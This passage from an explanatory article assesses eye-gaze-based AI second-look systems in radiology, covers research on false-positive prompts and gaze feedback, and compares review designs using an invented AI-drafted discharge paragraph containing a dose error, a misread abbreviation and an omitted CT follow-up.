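The researchers tested CoRaX on 271 existing recordings. The reports mentioned 332 abnormalities, and the researchers deleted or reversed 93 of these to imitate misses. CoRaX found 71 of the 93, or 76%. Morton, in *AI system integrates eye gaze data and radiology reports*, writes that it corrected 21.3% of errors, but that figure is 71 divided by all 332 abnormalities, most of which were still in the reports.

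Even the 76% may be too optimistic, because the radiologists in the recordings had seen and reported these abnormalities before the researchers removed them from the text. A radiologist who really misses a finding may look at it differently, or not at all. No radiologists used CoRaX in the test, and Morton reports that validation with them is still to come.

CoRaX made only nine false suggestions, but the test reports had about 34 missing findings per 100 X-rays. If radiologists missed 3 findings per 100 X-rays and the system performed equally well, it would make about 2.3 correct suggestions and 3.3 false ones. Another second-look system for chest X-rays, described in *Beyond the First Read* (2025), found 78% of simulated misses, but only 44% of its suggestions were right, which is about 99 false suggestions for every 78 misses found.

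False prompts take up attention. In *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recorded nine experienced doctors during 42 live procedures in which AI drew boxes around possible growths. The doctors' gaze moved towards 65% of the 817 false boxes and was typically occupied for 1.1 seconds, although the boxes typically lasted only 0.27 seconds. That adds up to roughly 14 seconds in a seven-minute examination, though some of these eye movements would probably have happened anyway. CoRaX would interrupt less because its suggestions come after the first reading, but radiologists would still spend time rejecting the false ones.

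A simpler design shows people which areas they haven't looked at. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, tested this in six experiments with 109 people who searched pictures for a faint shape. In one version, grey patches covered the picture and cleared only as the person looked at them. People took longer but were no more accurate. Only one of the six experiments showed a benefit, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated that experiment with more frequent targets. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, also found no improvement. These were laboratory searches, so radiologists might respond differently, but the results are discouraging.

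The grey patches also suggest a possible problem with hospitals requiring doctors to look at every paragraph before signing. A busy doctor could move their eyes down the page until the software counted every paragraph as viewed, without comparing anything with the patient's record.

Li and colleagues regard gaze recordings as biometric data and recommend keeping as little as possible, removing identities early and telling users that the data is being collected. In a hospital, managers or lawyers could also use such recordings to see which paragraphs a doctor had skipped before an error. Doctors who knew this would have another reason to look at the text just so the tracker records it.

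### Reviewing one discharge paragraph

Suppose an AI system drafts this paragraph about an invented patient:

"Mrs Reed, 74, came in with pneumonia and improved on antibiotics. She has a history of multiple sclerosis. She goes home on bisoprolol 5 mg daily, and her GP should check her blood pressure in two weeks."

The admission note lists bisoprolol 5 mg, but a doctor halved the dose on day three because the patient's pulse was slow. The same note contains "Hx MS", and a heart scan shows that "MS" here means mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The draft leaves out the 9 mm lung spot described in a CT report and the report's recommendation for another scan in three months.

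| Design | Wrong dose | Wrong abbreviation | Missing CT follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source link | Opens the admission note, which also says 5 mg | Shows "Hx MS" for the doctor to interpret | Nothing to click |
| Doctor's own list before the draft | Helps if the doctor remembers the change | Probably no help | Helps if the doctor remembers the scan |
| Confidence marks on the draft | Help if the software finds the day-three note | May mark "multiple sclerosis" as unsupported | Nothing to mark |
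| Highlights in the record | May show the day-three change | May show the heart scan | May show the CT recommendation |
| Tick box beside the current prescription | Shows 2.5 mg next to 5 mg | No help | No help |
| "Tests to repeat" heading | No help | No help | Helps if the doctor questions a blank or "none" |
| Gaze prompt | Can show that the doctor skipped the medications | Can't show how the doctor understood the term | Can show that the doctor never looked at the CT report |

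The source link is least effective at catching the error in Mrs Reed's dose, though it seems best suited to that kind of error. It leads to the outdated note from which the model took the dose. A doctor who follows the link, sees 5 mg in both the note and the AI output, and signs will still send Mrs Reed home on twice the intended dose. Showing the current prescription next to the sentence that states the dose would work much better.

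A doctor who has looked after Mrs Reed all week might check a short list of drug changes and outstanding tests in half a minute and spot both the wrong dose and the missing scan. A doctor who met her that morning may remember neither, and would depend on the current prescription and a highlight in the CT report. Both could easily miss the wrongly expanded abbreviation, because "multiple sclerosis" reads well and the linked note seems to support it. To correct it, they would have to know about her heart valve or open the heart scan. If the model had copied "MS" unchanged, as Duke's now does with medication text, the letter would not contain a false diagnosis, but her GP would still have to work out what "MS" meant.
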